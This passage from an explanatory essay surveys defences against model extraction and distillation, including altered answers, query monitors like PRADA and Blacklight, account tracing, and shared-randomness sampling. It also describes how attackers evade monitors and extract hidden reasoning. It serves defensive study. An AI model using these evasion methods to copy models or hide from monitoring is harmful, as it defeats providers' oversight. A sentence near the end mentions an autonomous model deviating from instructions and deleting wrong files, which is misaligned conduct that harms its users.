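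The paper reports that the defence lowers a copy's accuracy by up to 40% and lowers accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. Stronger protection reduces the service's accuracy further. A classifier of 17 kinds of flower was right 98.2% of the time without the defence, but its accuracy fell to about 91% when the threshold was strict enough to limit the copy's accuracy to 14.3%. An earlier defence, Prediction Poisoning, left the copy with 63.6% accuracy when users lost the same amount of accuracy. Prediction Poisoning distorts every answer, but the distorted answers still resemble the true ones. Even when the distortion was strong enough to reduce the service's own accuracy to zero, copies of the flower and digit classifiers were right about half the time.

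The defence mostly harms customers with difficult photographs. Suppose 5% of the bird service's genuine uploads score below the threshold, perhaps because they are blurred or show a young bird, and the service would have identified 60% of these correctly. The defence makes nearly all of those correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy drops by about three percentage points. Shafran and colleagues' experimental module, which altered answers in a similar way, also gave false answers for many genuine pictures.

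An attacker with realistic photographs avoids most of the effect, because the detector checks only the photograph and not who sent it. If 95% of the attacker's pictures pass, about 95% of the answers come from the real model, and a few wrong labels rarely ruin a copy. Kariyappa and Qureshi say that an attacker who can't reliably produce in-distribution inputs would need many more queries. It was reasonable to rely on that difficulty in 2019, but anyone can now use an image generator to make 10,000 pictures of sparrows.

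An attacker might also keep only the confident answers, since those are more likely to be true. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest making the true scores less confident or the false ones more confident, so that the two look alike. The first change makes the scores less informative for honest customers, and the second gives an honest customer with an unusual bird a wrong answer that looks certain.

### Recognising a sequence of queries

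A company can also look at a customer's queries together. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures the distance from each query to the nearest earlier query from the same customer that received the same label. For ordinary inputs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when they no longer do.

A defence can detect the substitute training of Papernot and colleagues from the distances between queries. Their method makes each new digit by moving every pixel of an earlier one by 0.1. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so the new image is at most $0.1\sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the old one. Two digits that people wrote separately are usually much further apart. Thousands of synthetic queries therefore add a cluster of short distances that ordinary use wouldn't produce. Juuti and colleagues reported that their detector, PRADA, detected every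 extraction attack known at the time with no false alarms.

PRADA relies on the attacker making new queries from old ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that it doesn't work against someone who sends unrelated real pictures, since those are no closer together than a customer's queries. They also object that the provider has to store each customer's past queries, and that several attackers can work together.

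*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem about later monitors. QUEEN tracks how sensitive a customer's queries are and starts distorting the answers once that sensitivity passes a threshold, while D-ADD looks for unusual distributions of queries within one account. An attacker with many accounts can make each one look ordinary.

Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares queries across all accounts. It is meant to catch an attacker who searches around one photograph by sending hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures. For each picture, Blacklight rounds the pixel values, computes short codes from overlapping stretches of them, and keeps a selection of the codes as a fingerprint. Two pictures that differ by a little noise share many codes, so the provider can find near-duplicates quickly without keeping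 the pictures. Blacklight detected all eight attacks that Li, Shan and colleagues tested, often after only a few queries.

These results are for attacks that didn't try to avoid the detector. Researchers have since designed attacks that account for such monitors and greatly reduce detection rates. An attacker can also do most of the work on a substitute model and send the service only one or two finished pictures, which leaves hardly any sequence of queries to detect.

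The effect on honest customers depends on how they use the service. A photographer might innocently upload twenty near-duplicate frames of the same sparrow, taken within two seconds. If the provider compares uploads across all accounts, a picture that many people upload after seeing it online may also trigger the alarm.

### A theoretical limit on monitoring

Better statistics can't remove every weakness of query monitoring. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed that for some kinds of model, a learner can choose useful queries that an efficient observer can't distinguish from random ones. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2022) applied this result to "observational" defences against model extraction, which judge a customer by the distribution of their queries.

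A good defence of this kind would let ordinary customers use the model freely and stop anyone trying to extract it. Karchmer proved that no efficient defence can guarantee both for models that can be computed by a decision tree whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs.

The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, someone has to find a secret string of bits from many clues. Each clue gives some positions in the string and whether the number of ones there is odd or even, but some clues are wrong. Cryptographers believe that no algorithm can solve large cases in a reasonable time, although nobody has proved it.

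The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a particular monitor may still catch every attacker it encounters in practice. No one has shown that a bird classifier has the simple form the proof requires. The attacker's queries also have to look like ordinary ones, so an attacker who doesn't know what customers send can't simply use the result. The theorem doesn't cover checks on identity or payment, because they don't depend on the queries.

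### Tracing accounts

Companies that sell language models rely heavily on such checks. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send this once, but the company became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow ability arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It has built classifiers to detect such patterns and requests that try to draw out Claude's reasoning, along with tools to identify coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for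 example, sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for several more signals in their September advisory: heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. They also want model companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, because each sees only part of a campaign.

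These signals all depend on the distiller needing many answers quickly, whether or not it knows the training data. Some honest customers have the same need. A researcher who runs the same test 10,000 times with small changes sends very repetitive traffic, and a start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular may reach its usage limit on the first day. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because distillers most often used those programmes to set up fake accounts. Distillers can replace banned accounts, and according to the advisory, some automatically switch to another route when a company blocks one.

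### Altered answers

The agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This is similar to Adaptive Misinformation, except that the company uses the account's behaviour as well as the input to decide whom to mislead.

According to the advisory, the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures. The altered answers therefore have to be good enough to pass the check but bad enough to harm the student model. The method also harms honest customers whom the service wrongly suspects. A customer whose request the service refuses can complain or go elsewhere, but one who receives subtly worse code may never find out why it fails.

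A company can instead alter the answers it gives every user. Antidistillation Sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this while the model writes. It uses a small model as a stand-in for the student to estimate which plausible next tokens would make the text least useful for training, and makes those tokens more likely. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that Antidistillation Sampling makes the model more expensive to run and can damage the visible reasoning. In some cases the model switched to another language partway through an English maths problem, or wrote garbled fragments, before giving the right answer. The paper proposes a different method that leaves the reasoning cleaner.

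Many companies hide a model's full reasoning and show customers only a summary. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that summaries can introduce false statements and leave out important steps. These defences may also look stronger than they are if researchers test the student model, which is trained on the protected answers, too early. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that student models that seemed to have gained little from those answers could still do well after reinforcement learning.

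### Giving many accounts the same randomness

Diao and colleagues try to hinder distillers without making any single answer worse. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so its answer $x$ depends on the prompt $q$ and on some random numbers $\epsilon$:

$$x = G(q, \epsilon).$$

Normally, every request gets new random numbers, $\epsilon$. Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS) groups prompts by meaning, counts how often each account has asked about each group, and generates $\epsilon$ from the group, the count and a secret key. Suppose two accounts each ask for the first time how to tell a house sparrow from a tree sparrow. Both get the same random numbers, and so the same answer if they use the same words. When either account asks again, its count has gone up, so it gets new random numbers and a different answer.

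This looks exactly like ordinary sampling to a customer with one account, because every answer comes from the model's original distribution and repeated answers are independent. But a distiller with hundreds of accounts gets many near-copies.

The loss is easiest to calculate for a model that takes no prompts. Suppose a distiller has $K$ accounts and each collects $T$ answers. With ordinary sampling, the upper limit on the gap between the student's error on the collected answers and its error on new ones shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With LADS, all accounts receive the same $T$ answers, so the limit shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. A distiller that collects 1,000 answers from each of 100 accounts under LADS has 100,000 answers but only 1,000 different ones, and the limit is ten times as large as with ordinary sampling. Diao and colleagues cite earlier results that these limits are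 close to the real values.

When customers do write prompts, the effect depends on how varied the distiller's prompts need to be. Diao and colleagues tested image generation, with requests spread over 50 accounts, as well as maths and programming. For the language tests, the teacher was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and the students had 7 or 8 billion. The students did worse under LADS in all three areas.

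A distiller who asks about very different subjects would get fewer related answers and probably lose less. The disclosed campaigns concentrated on a few abilities, so it makes sense to defend against distillers with a narrow focus. But even for them, a hard maths problem may have only one correct answer, so independent sampling would have added little variety for the distiller to lose.

Diao and colleagues' "lossless" guarantee covers only one customer with one account. Two pupils who ask for an essay on the same subject may still hand in nearly the same essay. A company that gives each employee an account and collects their ideas would also get less variety than before.

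### The results that Anthropic and OpenAI report

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by about 90 to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure covers only "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which had become 10 to 100 times lower.

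许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three layers of protection:

- Customers have less access to the reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation with the newest models, which distillers had done to get at the reasoning. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%.
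- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, customers also pay for blocked requests, provided that the safeguard involved has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 blocked requests in every million honest ones. If one request in 1,000 came from a distiller and the classifier caught them all, about half of the blocked requests would still be honest. The customers who sent them pay without getting an answer. Anthropic acknowledges that it wrongly blocks some requests and that some developers have to update their software. It also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens.

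Distillers who lose all of the full reasoning may still keep much of the benefit of distillation. 许 reports an Anthropic test in which a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. The fall in reasoning tokens therefore doesn't mean that distillation has become 90 to 99% less useful. Distillers can also still use Claude to write finished programs, invent tasks and grade a student's attempts.

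Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers moved to methods that its classifiers miss, measured extraction would fall by more than actual extraction. The company calls the evidence early and warns that distillers can turn to other companies' models if those have weaker protection.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, describes a similar combination of safeguards on single requests and investigations of whole campaigns. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API now drops the reasoning that came after it. Classifiers also check for reasoning in what the model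 sends to outside tools.

This figure is a success rate for attacks that OpenAI chose, whereas Anthropic's is the amount of text that real distillers obtained. The success rate can't show how well the safeguards will work against a new kind of attack, and the amount of text can fall because distillers lose interest or go elsewhere.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. When a model works alone for hours, its reasoning often shows the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. Someone who can't read it may not discover the problem until the model has deleted the wrong files.

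### Keeping the training data secret

Keeping training data secret is a much weaker defence than keeping a password secret, because a nearly correct password is useless to an attacker, while similar data often works almost as well as the original. For example, CIFAR-100 pictures worked almost as well as the original data when Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier.

The bird company gains little by hiding which photographs it used. The web is full of pictures of common birds, free pretrained models already distinguish feathers from leaves, and image generators can fill some of the gaps. Hiding the photographs helps more for obscure species that few people have photographed. A manufacturer that trains a classifier on X-ray scans of its own machine parts benefits much more from secrecy, because outsiders can't easily find or generate similar scans. Returning only labels and giving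 false answers to unfamiliar inputs should also work better for the manufacturer, since its attackers have to send poorer queries.

That protection lasts only until someone publishes similar data. If a hospital or a rival manufacturer releases a large collection of scans, a model that was hard to copy can become easy to copy, even if its owner changes nothing.

Keeping training data secret also hinders people with good reasons to examine a model. The auditors in Egler and colleagues' study found harmful fine-tuning much more reliably when they could read the training data. If a company published a list of its training data, a photographer could check whether it included her pictures. The company can give auditors private access instead, but that doesn't help the photographer.

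Before relying on the secrecy of its training data, the company can test how well that secrecy prevents copying. It can ask someone who has never seen the data to collect or generate pictures, query the service with them, and train a copy on the answers. The company then trains a second copy the same way, using the same number of its private photographs, and compares how often each copy agrees with the service on photographs from real customers. If the two agree with it about equally often, hiding the data does little to prevent copying.
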